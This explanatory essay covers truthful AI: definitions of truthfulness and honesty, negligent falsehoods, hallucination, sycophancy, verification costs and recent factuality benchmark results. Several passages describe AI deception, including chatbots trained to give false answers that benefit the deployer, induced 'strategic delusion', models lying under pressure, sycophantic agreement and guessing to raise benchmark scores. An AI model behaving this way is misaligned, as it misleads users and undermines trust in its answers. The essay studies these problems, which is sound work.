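# What truthful AI could do for individual knowledge, science, social science and news

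## What is a truthful AI system?

A truthful AI system is one whose statements are true. Discussions of truthful AI today are mostly about large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text. Given the words "the capital of France is", such a model will almost certainly continue with "Paris". Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now use them to ask questions, summarise research and follow the news.

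*Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is an early and fairly detailed account of what truthfulness could mean for AI systems. Most of the authors worked at the University of Oxford, and one worked at OpenAI. The best-known language model at the time, GPT-3, made mistakes so often that most people knew not to trust it, and lying was still, in the paper's words, "a human problem". The authors expected that to change. The paper begins by defining its terms, argues that truthful AI would bring wide social benefits, and sketches institutions that could certify it.

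A definition of truthful AI has to distinguish between several kinds of answer. Suppose a woman asks her health insurer's chatbot whether her policy covers a certain operation, which it does. The chatbot may answer "Yes", which is true. It may answer "No" because the insurer gave it last year's policy, which excluded the operation. This answer is false but consistent with all the information the system had. It may also answer "No" because its training rewarded it whenever a customer gave up on a claim, which is close to what people ordinarily call a lie. The woman cannot tell these two false answers apart. Or the chatbot may say that many policies of this type exclude the operation, which is true but will probably lead her to think that hers does too.

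### Truth, belief and lies

Evans and colleagues call a system *truthful* if whatever it states is true, and *honest* if whatever it states is something it believes. To connect the two they add the word *undeluded*, for a system whose beliefs are true. In logical notation, for every statement S:

- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

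A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful. Honesty alone is not enough, as the example of the chatbot with the outdated policy shows. The paper also holds that a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest. The definitions do not strictly entail this, because a system could state a truth that it does not believe, but doing so over thousands of questions would take remarkable luck. In practice, the paper treats truthfulness as a matter of degree and uses "truthful AI" to include systems that only rarely state falsehoods.

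It is harder to say what it means for software to believe something, and the paper takes no firm position on this. It suggests that a good way of ascribing beliefs would identify states that predict what the system does when it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. The paper finds it unclear whether GPT-3 had any such states, so it defines a *lie* without mentioning belief: a false statement that some process has selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. Other researchers keep closer to ordinary usage. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for instance, counts a false answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. If the insurer's chatbot was trained with rewards for abandoned claims, it could give the customer the false "No" without having any beliefs about her policy. It would not have lied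 in the ordinary sense, but she would be just as badly off.

Developers do not all use the words this way either. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists "truthful" among the qualities it wants in the model and defines it as sincerely asserting only what the model believes to be true, which is honesty in the 2021 paper's terms. It also lists "non-deceptive", which rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

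That last entry would catch the remark about "many policies of this type", but the definition of truthfulness in the 2021 paper would not. The paper sets out a wider ideal of systems that do not mislead, which it calls broad truthfulness, but describes it as too vague to enforce and adopts the narrower aim of avoiding false statements. For misleading truths it proposes truthfulness amplification, in which the user asks further questions, though this works only if the user thinks to ask them. If the customer then asks "Does my own policy exclude it?", the chatbot has to tell her the truth, state an outright falsehood or decline to answer, and declining ought to make her suspicious.

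### Why the standard is truth

Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty as the standard for AI mainly because outsiders can check it, though honesty might seem fairer to demand since nobody can be right about everything. An examiner can check whether a statement about a policy is true by reading the policy, but checking whether the statement was honest requires access to the system's beliefs. A developer who wanted to escape an honesty test could build a system whose inner workings nobody can interpret. Responsibility is also hard to assign when a system has many parts. The paper compares this to a company that deceives the public through a spokeswoman who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false.

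The paper also raises a concern about incentives. Suppose training punishes dishonesty but still rewards a false statement, such as the claim that an expensive product is the safest. A system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. The paper calls this strategic delusion. A developer could cause it on purpose, and could even make the system hold the belief only when talking to customers. A rule that requires true statements closes this loophole, because it prohibits sincere falsehoods too.

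Reading a model's beliefs is less far-fetched than it was in 2021. Researchers now train probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input and estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on one subject work well on most others but fail on falsehoods that a model produces to please its user. Probes trained on all the types of statement together did well, which is encouraging for an examiner who knows beforehand what sort of lie to look for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that honesty has no working definition when researchers lack insight into a model's beliefs.

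There is also evidence that a standard of truth, used alone, can miss dishonesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model believes with what it states under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, and leading models that did well on truthfulness tests often lied under pressure. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for Dutch-language government use, found a similar gap. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score for factuality, 0.76, and the lowest for honesty, 0.14, while its predecessor GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Across all the models in that evaluation the two scores rose together slightly, so the gap appears in some recent models but is not a general rule. Still, a model can answer plain factual questions correctly and mislead when it has a reason to. The 2021 paper allows for this by keeping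 tests of honesty as a supplement to tests of truth.

A more basic objection is that truth may be too high a standard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define truthfulness and honesty mathematically. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the thing asked about, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the system's own model of the world. Their example is a system that reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and then has to answer whether the sun was shining. The system can always be honest by giving its best guess, but the guess may be false because the reports don't include sunshine. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that the two standards coincide for a sufficiently capable system that has enough information to work out the answer, but many real questions don't come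 with that much information.

### Negligent falsehoods

The 2021 paper answers this objection by proposing a standard that forbids *negligent falsehoods* rather than all false statements. Negligent falsehoods are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

The definition allows for the limits of both the examiners and the system. Examiners often cannot be sure what is false, so they can only judge whether a statement was too likely to be false. The threshold will vary with the subject and with how confidently the statement is worded, so a claim that is probably true can still fail if the system presents it as certain. Examiners would also consider what information the system had and how well current AI can handle the topic, because the system may have had no way to avoid the error.

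Evans and colleagues suggest that examiners decide whether a false claim was negligent by comparing the system with others. If examiners considered the system's own ability instead, developers could excuse any falsehood by deploying a weak model. Suppose a sales chatbot claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one band of it. The claim was negligent if nearly every comparable system would have given a more accurate answer or admitted ignorance. This comparison doesn't work if all the systems in a trade have the same incentive to exaggerate, and examiners might then have to build their own reference system.

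The insurer's chatbot made an honest mistake when it answered "No" based on last year's policy. But the insurer should have given it the current policy, so by the paper's standard the insurer is plausibly as responsible as if the chatbot had known the right answer. The same "No" would be excusable if the policy had changed a minute earlier because of an event nobody could have foreseen.

The target is a negligence standard rather than perfect truthfulness, because no system that makes many statements can expect to be right every time. Perfection may even be mathematically impossible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will produce false output on some inputs. A rule that every system breaks would also give developers little reason to improve. The negligence standard becomes stricter as AI improves, because examiners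 can reasonably expect more, and the proposed penalties grow steeply with the severity of the falsehood. However, the standard loses some of the simplicity that was a reason to prefer truthfulness to honesty, because examiners must judge what a system could have worked out, even though they need not know what it believed.

### Hallucination, calibration and sycophancy

Three further terms describe how current models go wrong, or how they might signal that they are about to.

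A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Some hallucinations contradict the question itself. In ten trials, the same model said there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

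*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often its statements prove true. If a well-calibrated system gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Good calibration helps readers judge how much to trust an answer, but Evans and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated system can still lie. A system that assigns 90 per cent confidence to ten statements, nine obviously true and one obviously false, is perfectly calibrated, yet the false statement may be the only one anyone was going to act on.

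*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as when a student writes that she is sure the First World War began in 1915 and the model agrees. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the most popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who describe responses that follow the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers have not properly distinguished sycophancy from personalisation, the ordinary adjustment of an answer to the person who asked. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for telling when a response is sycophantic: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves towards the cue, and independent judgement or proper correction suffers as a result. Warmth and politeness are not sycophantic by this test, but unearned praise for a weak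 business plan may be, even if it contains no false statement of fact.

A sycophantic falsehood is closer to a lie, in the 2021 sense, than a hallucinated birthday is. Nobody benefits from a wrong birthday, but agreeing with a mistaken user wins approval, and training that rewards approval selects for such answers whether or not the model "knows" better.

### Answering little and answering much

A system that never makes a statement is perfectly truthful by the definitions above. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but is useless. Developers therefore have to aim for a system whose statements are true and that will state a good share of what is true when asked. Logicians call the ideal versions of these two properties soundness and completeness.

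Suppose one system answers twenty out of a hundred questions, all correctly, and declines the rest, while another answers all hundred and gets eighty-five right. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know", so the second system would win by 85 to 20. A user might still not consider it better, because she cannot tell which fifteen answers are wrong. If a mistake would be expensive, she has to check all hundred, and the time or money this takes may outweigh the benefit. She would not have to check the first system's answers, but she would have to find the other eighty elsewhere. A well-calibrated system could serve her better than either by answering everything and marking the thirty answers it was least sure of, provided that nearly all the errors fell among those thirty.

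An answer hedged so heavily that it conveys nothing is much like silence. The narrow standard proposed in 2021 permits both, and the proposal relied on impatient users to push developers towards plainer speech. Anthropic also wants its model to volunteer information that a user would want, though this is a weak duty that other considerations can outweigh, and it treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

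### What four kinds of user need

How truthful a source should be and how much it should cover depend on who is asking. People with questions about their health, money or rights usually want an answer about their own case, and most cannot check it. They need a source that gives direct answers and makes clear when it can't answer.

Natural scientists build on one another's results, so errors spread to later work. Evans and colleagues describe a literature review written by an AI system that sometimes overclaims because bold claims please the average reader. A careful scientist could not rely on any of it, even if most of it were accurate and insightful. She needs claims she can trace to their evidence, each stated with no more confidence than that evidence supports.

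Social scientists need the same, but they work more often on questions where competent people disagree, such as how a minimum wage affects employment. On these questions, a source has to report the disagreement fairly, and a confident answer in either direction may be negligent. Some social scientists also use models to simulate survey respondents, prompting them to answer as a given kind of person would. These models should give the answers those people would actually give, including ones based on mistaken beliefs, because the aim is to describe the people accurately.

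News readers need current, correctly attributed statements about events whose facts may change within hours. The 2021 paper likened a truthful system to a knowledgeable journalist whom anyone could question in person. It also noted that such a system could still choose its evidence selectively, and a reader hearing about an event for the first time would find it hard to notice what is missing.

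## Why would truthful AI benefit a whole society?

Evans and colleagues argue that false statements from AI systems do damage whether or not people believe them. In the earlier example, an insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a woman that her policy excludes an operation. If she believes it, she may go without the operation or pay for it herself. If she has learnt to distrust the chatbot, she avoids that mistake. But she can't tell its false answers from its true ones, so she will also ignore it when it correctly says that the policy covers her.

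Deception leaves her worse informed than she was before she asked, while distrust only leaves her where she would have been without a chatbot, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. But distrust can spread beyond chatbots. A careless writer may copy a chatbot's false claim into a Wikipedia article, and someone else may then repeat it in a book. A reader determined to avoid every AI falsehood would have to doubt the book too.

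The public can't count on experts to expose these falsehoods either. When a newspaper prints a false story, everyone sees the same words, including people who know it's false. A chatbot talks to each person separately, so it could give the false version to people who know little about the subject and the true version to specialists, who would then see nothing to expose. One system might hold millions of such conversations, and a careful user can protect only herself.

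### Trust but verify

People could instead check what AI systems tell them. Confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. The woman, for example, can ask which page of the policy mentions the operation and read that page. Evans and colleagues accept this, but reply that checking takes a lot of work when the evidence is hard to obtain or reason about, or when there are a great many statements. Some systems also don't show how they reached an answer, because the reasoning has been discarded or contains trade secrets or someone's private data.

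Suppose an AI system writes a literature review containing 200 factual claims. A researcher needs 3 minutes to check a claim, and she always catches any error in a claim she checks. She later loses 100 minutes to each error she misses. Checking every claim takes her 600 minutes, however accurate the review is. If she trusts the review instead, the time she loses depends on its error rate.

| Error rate | Errors in the review | Cost of trusting | Cost of checking everything |
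|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1,000 minutes | 600 minutes |
| 3% | 6 | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| 1% | 2 | 200 minutes | 600 minutes |

She should check everything at 5 per cent and trust the review at 1 per cent. Better AI therefore saves her time only if it is accurate enough for her to stop checking. An improvement from 5 per cent to 4 per cent would save her nothing, because trusting the review would still lose her 800 minutes, more than checking would. An improvement to 1 per cent would save her 400 minutes on every review.

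She gets that saving only if she knows the error rate. If the system's error rate has fallen to 1 per cent but she still believes it is 5, she spends 600 minutes on checks and gains nothing from the improvement. The opposite mistake wastes as much time. If she believes the rate is 1 per cent when it is 5, she loses 1,000 minutes when checking would have taken 600. This is why the 2021 proposal includes certifiers as well as better systems.

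Errors also matter more when a conclusion depends on several claims. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and each is independently true with probability 0.95, all ten are true with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If each is true with probability 0.99, this rises to about 0.90. Real errors are rarely independent, since a system that has misread a clinical trial may get everything it says about that trial wrong. This clustering makes it somewhat more likely that all ten claims are true, but when the conclusion fails, several of the claims may be false at once.

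Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become the scarce resource. In their model, the cost of producing AI output falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and hardly falls. They note that the first widely adopted AI products were ones whose output a person can judge in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. On longer tasks, firms have a reason to skip the checks, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage. Likewise, if half of the 100 minutes fell on colleagues who relied on the researcher's work, she would stop checking once the error rate fell below 6 per cent rather than 3.

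Catalini and colleagues argue that using a second AI system to check the first produces false confidence when both have the same blind spots. They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that AI is taking over. All this is theory rather than measurement, but it explains why a society might end up with too little checking even if every firm behaves sensibly.

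### Shared facts

Evans and colleagues claim three broad social benefits: a better-informed public, more trust between people and in institutions, and better democratic decisions. They argue for these benefits but do not test them. They note that some benefits require truthful AI to be almost everywhere. A scientist gains from a truthful research assistant even if only a few laboratories have one. But voters get their beliefs from newspapers, schools, friends and celebrities, so adding one truthful chatbot would change little.

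People might not share the same picture of the world even if every home had a truthful AI system. Suppose a councillor votes for a budget that closes a library and opens a clinic, and her opponent's chatbot tells library users about the library but never mentions the clinic. The chatbot misleads them even though everything it says is true. The 2021 paper recommends asking follow-up questions, and these needn't require the user to guess what is missing. A library user could ask whether a day of their own research would change their mind, and a truthful chatbot would have to say yes or refuse to answer, but the user would still have to think of asking.

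Outsiders could look for this kind of selection without waiting for users to notice it. Lukas Finnveden, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, suggests an experiment in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Evaluators would let people talk to a system and then question them on related topics. If people did systematically worse after the conversation, the system would probably be misleading them, even if each of its statements were true. Finnveden also favours a rule against telling different audiences directly contradictory things, but the opponent's chatbot would not break that rule, because leaving facts out doesn't contradict anything.

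People who rely on the same AI systems may come to share mistakes as well as facts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures" in which everyone frames problems and weighs evidence in the way a few AI systems do. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a mathematical model in which replacing several specialised AI systems that pool local knowledge with one global system makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one matter.

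The most awkward challenge to the argument is that more accurate AI could leave a society knowing less. A gardener who works out why her tomatoes are dying solves her own problem and, if she tells the neighbours, adds a little to what the district knows. If an AI system gives her the answer, she has nothing new to tell them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models both effects of human effort. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. Once AI advice passes a certain level of accuracy, people may make so little effort that general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though the personal advice remains good. In that case, society is best off with advice of intermediate accuracy. The policy conclusion in a summary from MIT is a temporary moratorium on AI agents while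 public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI has met their immediate needs. If the gardener goes on experimenting because she enjoys it, general knowledge may survive. The paper's model also offers a less drastic remedy, which is to improve how people share and pool what they find out. In the model, this always makes society better off.

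### Trust between strangers

The sale of a used car shows why trust matters. The seller knows that the car is sound, but the buyer doesn't. The buyer therefore offers a price that allows for hidden faults, and the seller refuses it, even though both would have been happy with a sale at a fair price. Evans and colleagues suggest that a truthful AI system could pass on the seller's information and allow the sale to go ahead.

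This works only if the system's truthfulness is common knowledge. The buyer must believe that the system is truthful, and the seller must expect him to believe it, or she won't bother to use it. A dishonest seller could also lie about which system she is using. The paper proposes a public list of companies with certified systems and penalties for any company that secretly deploys a different one. It acknowledges that the assurance is imperfect, but a buyer who trusts the seller not to lie about something so easy to expose can then rely on the system for smaller matters. The system must also have the relevant facts. If nobody has inspected the gearbox, a truthful system can only tell the buyer that it hasn't been inspected.

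Many deals depend on promises rather than facts about the past. The paper proposes extending the standard to promises by counting one as false if the speaker breaks it without a substantial and unforeseeable reason. It also warns of a danger in making private facts so easy to confirm. For example, a health insurer might insist that applicants let their AI assistants disclose everything about them.

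The economic benefits could be large. Research that the paper cites attributes about a fifth of the variation in income per head between countries to differences in trust. Separate forecasts estimate that AI will add $13 trillion to $15.7 trillion a year to the world economy by 2030, from which the paper infers that truthfulness standards might be worth tens of billions of dollars a year by then. This is meant only as a rough indication of scale. The link between trust and income doesn't show that AI can raise trust, and the forecasts don't cover truthfulness.

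### Better voting

A voter with false beliefs about the candidates, or about what their policies would do, can't choose well. Evans and colleagues infer that truthful AI would improve elections by correcting such beliefs. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Bai and colleagues in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences on contested political issues. But a candidate could use AI to sway voters in this way with only true statements. The paper adds that citizens who let AI form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves, and it recommends systems that offer several options instead of just one.

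Elections also depend on the questions that are hardest to settle, where powerful groups have the most to gain from controlling whoever judges the truth. The 2021 paper suggests, more modestly, that systems could help voters with uncontroversial matters and either add heavy caveats to the rest or avoid it. A chatbot that reliably reported how the councillor voted and what the budget contained would be useful, but it couldn't tell anyone whether the clinic was worth giving up the library.

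### Making honesty pay

The benefits described so far come from what AI systems say. AI could also make it easier to check what people say, and Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five tools for this.

| Tool | What it would do | Rough cost or main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Add context to misleading content anywhere on the web | 1 to 10 US cents for a post as long as a tweet |
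| Rhetoric highlighting | Mark loaded language, selective quotation and misrepresented sources | From $1 to hundreds of dollars for an hour's reading |
| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises | From cents to hundreds of dollars per person, and a risk of lawsuits |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for calibration, bias, sycophancy and manipulation, and publish rankings | Most people won't look at the rankings |
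| Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence | Complex to build and most useful at large scale |

The first tool extends an existing system on X, where users write corrections to posts and the site displays those that readers across the political spectrum find helpful. Bots had begun writing some of these corrections by late 2025. The tests of AI systems would include "flip tests", in which an evaluator changes only which company or ideology a position belongs to and checks whether the system's judgement changes. A stricter "pedantic mode" would penalise any wording that a careful reader could read as saying something false.

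Fast checking can partly replace truthful AI. If these tools cut the researcher's checks from 3 minutes to 6 seconds each, she could check all 200 claims in 20 minutes, which would be better than trusting the review even if only 1 per cent of its claims were wrong. But the tools are AI systems too, so she would need to know how often they were wrong.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from people behaving differently when they know that others can check them. It describes two stable states that a society might settle into. In one, most public statements are honest, so a suspected lie stands out, somebody finds it worth investigating, and honesty is generally the best policy. In the other, lying is so common that another lie attracts little attention, and people often benefit from lying.

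Suppose a false claim gains a politician 10,000 votes if it goes unnoticed, and exposure would leave him 40,000 votes worse off than if he had kept quiet. On average, the claim gains him votes as long as his chance of exposure is below one in five. Tools that make checking easier raise that chance, but they don't raise the penalty, which depends on how much voters mind, and voters who are used to lies may mind very little. A commenter on a later essay by Forethought similarly suggested that most of the task may be getting people to want accurate beliefs at all. The essay predicts that politicians will respond to rhetoric highlighting with subtler language, but that the net effect would still be good. Slow adoption could weaken the effect further.

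### Why early practices might last

This is urgent because society may not be able to correct a bad start later. Finnveden's *Project ideas* gives three reasons. People with poor methods for judging what is true may use those same methods to judge the alternatives, and so never switch. Reputation takes years to build, which gives the first trusted institution in a field an advantage over later, possibly better ones. Agreement on methods is easier to reach before anyone knows the results. Two political parties might accept an AI system's way of weighing the evidence on minimum wages while each expects it to favour its own side, but after the verdict, the losing party has a reason to call the system unreliable.

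Finnveden adds that people may ask AI assistants to filter what they read. Someone who tells an assistant to protect her from views she finds reprehensible won't find out if one of them is right. He is more confident that AI will greatly affect what people believe than that early choices will have lasting effects.

Forethought describes feedback loops that could make AI either more or less truthful. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so the accuracy of that text affects the accuracy of later models. Users who grow up with careful systems will expect care, which gives developers a market for it, but users accustomed to flattery may want more of it. The essay cites the Scientific Revolution as a case of good practices reinforcing themselves, and cults as a case of bad practices doing so. These examples show that such loops are possible, but not how strong they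 would be with AI.

Distorting what a society believes has always required many willing helpers, and people who notice that they have been misled find new ways to judge their sources. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both restraints, because automated labour can replace the helpers and the technology changes faster than people adapt. How well or badly informed a society can become is also limited, because some things remain uncertain whatever tools people have, and reality eventually contradicts many false beliefs. The essay concludes that AI could leave society better or worse informed, and suggests that the bad extreme may be easier to reach than the good one.

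If early practices do last, early mistakes will last too. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes one version of this, "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre fact-checking tool becomes popular before anything better exists and then recommends itself over its rivals. A developer can't solve the problem by holding its own tool back, since another tool will become popular instead. The article argues for tools that outsiders can inspect, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust.

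### What truthfulness would cost

Evans and colleagues concede that even a well-designed standard would have three drawbacks. The first is that it would rule out some useful falsehoods. Fiction and simplified lessons for children are easy to keep, because a system can say beforehand that it is telling a story or leaving out complications. But other falsehoods work only if the listener doesn't recognise them, such as lies told to protect a whistleblower's identity, stop a disturbed person from harming himself, support an undercover police operation or be kind about a haircut.

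The paper recommends that assistants refuse to answer questions about secrets. They must refuse consistently, because an assistant that says "No, she isn't the source" about innocent employees and "I can't comment" about the guilty one reveals who the source is. Social norms or laws could also discourage people from asking an assistant about its owner's private life. The paper leaves room for narrow exceptions for police work, perhaps with a court order, provided that systems are truthful about the general circumstances in which they might lie. It offers less help with white lies about a haircut, because refusing to comment would hint at the answer and adding a caveat would make the reply less kind.

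The second drawback is that trust makes the remaining errors more dangerous. A researcher who checks a review with a 5 per cent error rate finds all ten errors. If she instead trusts a review with a 1 per cent error rate, she saves time but leaves two errors in her work. That is usually worthwhile, but one of those errors might be in a drug dose. The paper predicts that total harm will fall even if rare disasters become more likely, and it recommends extra checks wherever the stakes are high. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a claim that would waste 10,000 minutes if wrong carries an expected loss of 100 minutes, so a 3-minute check is well worth doing.

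The third cost is money. Developers would have to build more truthful systems and somebody would have to pay the examiners, which could make some uses of AI too expensive. The paper argues that the alternatives cost money too, and that the cost of checking individual statements grows with their number, whereas much of the cost of a standard is upfront. The standard could also start low and rise as truthfulness became cheaper to achieve. In some fields where a falsehood would do great harm, the paper would set a high minimum from the start, even if people in those fields had to do without AI until a system could meet it at a reasonable price.

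## How truthful are current systems, and why do they still say false things?

*TruthfulQA* (2021) by Lin, Hilton and Evans, an early test of truthfulness, consists of questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model trained on text from the internet may well repeat the popular myth that you will get arthritis. When the test came out, larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write.

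Ren and colleagues observed that by 2025 most leading models did well on truthfulness tests. Some newer tests use harder questions and let the model decline to answer, while others pressure the model to say something it doesn't believe.

### Scores in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, launched this version in October 2026. A model gains a point for each correct answer, loses a point for each wrong one, and gets zero points for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many answers wrong as right scores 0.

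In early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking with 54, followed by two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68 per cent, but lost points because it rarely declined to answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. Carbon's rate was 11 per cent. The other figures in this table are calculated from the published ones, so they are approximate.

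| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Someone who acted on every full answer would be wrong about 7 per cent of the time with Carbon and 24 per cent of the time with Fable 5.1. The researcher in the earlier example could stop checking only if the error rate was below 3 per cent. But these questions are deliberately difficult, and both models would presumably make fewer errors on ordinary ones. An earlier version, Fable 5, had a similar profile, ranking first for recall and 15th for avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*.

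A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful. In September, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. The same net score can also reflect very different error rates. A model would score 54 if it got 54 per cent of the questions right and declined the rest, or if it got 77 per cent right and 23 per cent wrong. Carbon, which scored 54, is much closer to the first case, though Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took its score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable.

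Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the original version. The October version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

Developers also test their own models. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview covers invented facts in several languages, questions with false premises, and hallucinations about material in the prompt. An online summary, hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, says that Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. But in September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had a slightly lower net score on factual questions than Mythos 5. It declined fewer questions and gave more right answers,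 but also more wrong ones.

Outsiders can find AI companies' test reports hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra listed only the best result from any effort setting as the score for each test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the accompanying technical report doesn't always explain the tests properly.

None of these scores fully measures calibration. A correct answer earns the same point on AA-Omniscience whether the model's confidence was 55 or 99 per cent, but a user deciding whether to check the answer would want to know how high that confidence was.

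### Copying human mistakes

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the patterns of a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, often by rewarding answers that people or other AI systems prefer. Some false statements come from pretraining, because the text contains mistakes and half-truths. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which helps explain why questions about cracked knuckles are no longer much of a challenge.

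In one influential mathematical account, a model can repeat a human mistake without hallucinating. *Innovation* (2026) describes this framework, by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the source of the training text. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates only when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. So if Wikipedia gives the wrong year for a battle, a model hallucinates by giving the right year but not by repeating the wrong one. Even a model with no hallucinations of this kind would be only as truthful as its sources.

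### Facts too rare to learn

Removing every false sentence from the training text wouldn't be enough either. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would still lead to errors. Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones.

Imagine a pile of statements. Half are true and come from the training text, and half are false and come at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile, because it gives every statement some probability. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the model accepts a statement as true when its probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. With V standing for the number of valid statements, the paper shows that:

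error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between how often the model would produce the statements it accepts and how often they occur in real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this gap is small after pretraining.

The formula follows from the two mistakes that the model can make when sorting:

- It may accept false statements. Each of them has a probability above 1/E, so if the model accepts a tenth of all the falsehoods, it must produce falsehoods at least a tenth of the time.
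- It may reject true statements. If the rejected ones make up a tenth of real text, a well-calibrated model spends about a tenth of its own output on statements it rejects. Very little of that output can be true, because each rejected statement is improbable and there are few true ones. The remainder must be false.

Each mistake concerns only half of the pile, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

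Birthdays show how strong the result can be. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.003. A model with no information about someone's birthday can't sort right dates from wrong ones better than chance, so its sorting error is one half. If δ is close to zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.7 per cent when the model names a date. Picking dates at random would give about the same error rate.

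The paper also gives a rule for estimating how many such facts there are. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The rule draws on a method statisticians have long used, which estimates how much they have not seen from how much they have seen only once. For example, if a birdwatcher makes 100 sightings and 20 are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20 per cent chance that her next sighting will be of a new species.

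Models sometimes also fail at simple tasks that don't depend on rare facts, such as counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a model that is poorly suited to the problem.

The theorem applies to models straight after pretraining, so it doesn't show that every finished chatbot must hallucinate. A chatbot that recited memorised truths and declined to answer anything else would make no errors but leave most questions unanswered. Kalai and colleagues mention other theoretical work that finds a similar conflict between avoiding false output and producing the full range of true output. It is harder to explain why chatbots still guess after post-training, when they could admit ignorance.

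### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame false answers on the tests used to evaluate models. Most of these tests treat a wrong answer no worse than "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score, and developers who want to rank high on leaderboards have a reason to train models that guess. School exams give people the same incentive, but outside school people also learn the consequences of being confidently wrong.

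The remedy in the paper is to tell the model how confident it needs to be and to set a penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer gains 1 point, "I don't know" gains 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

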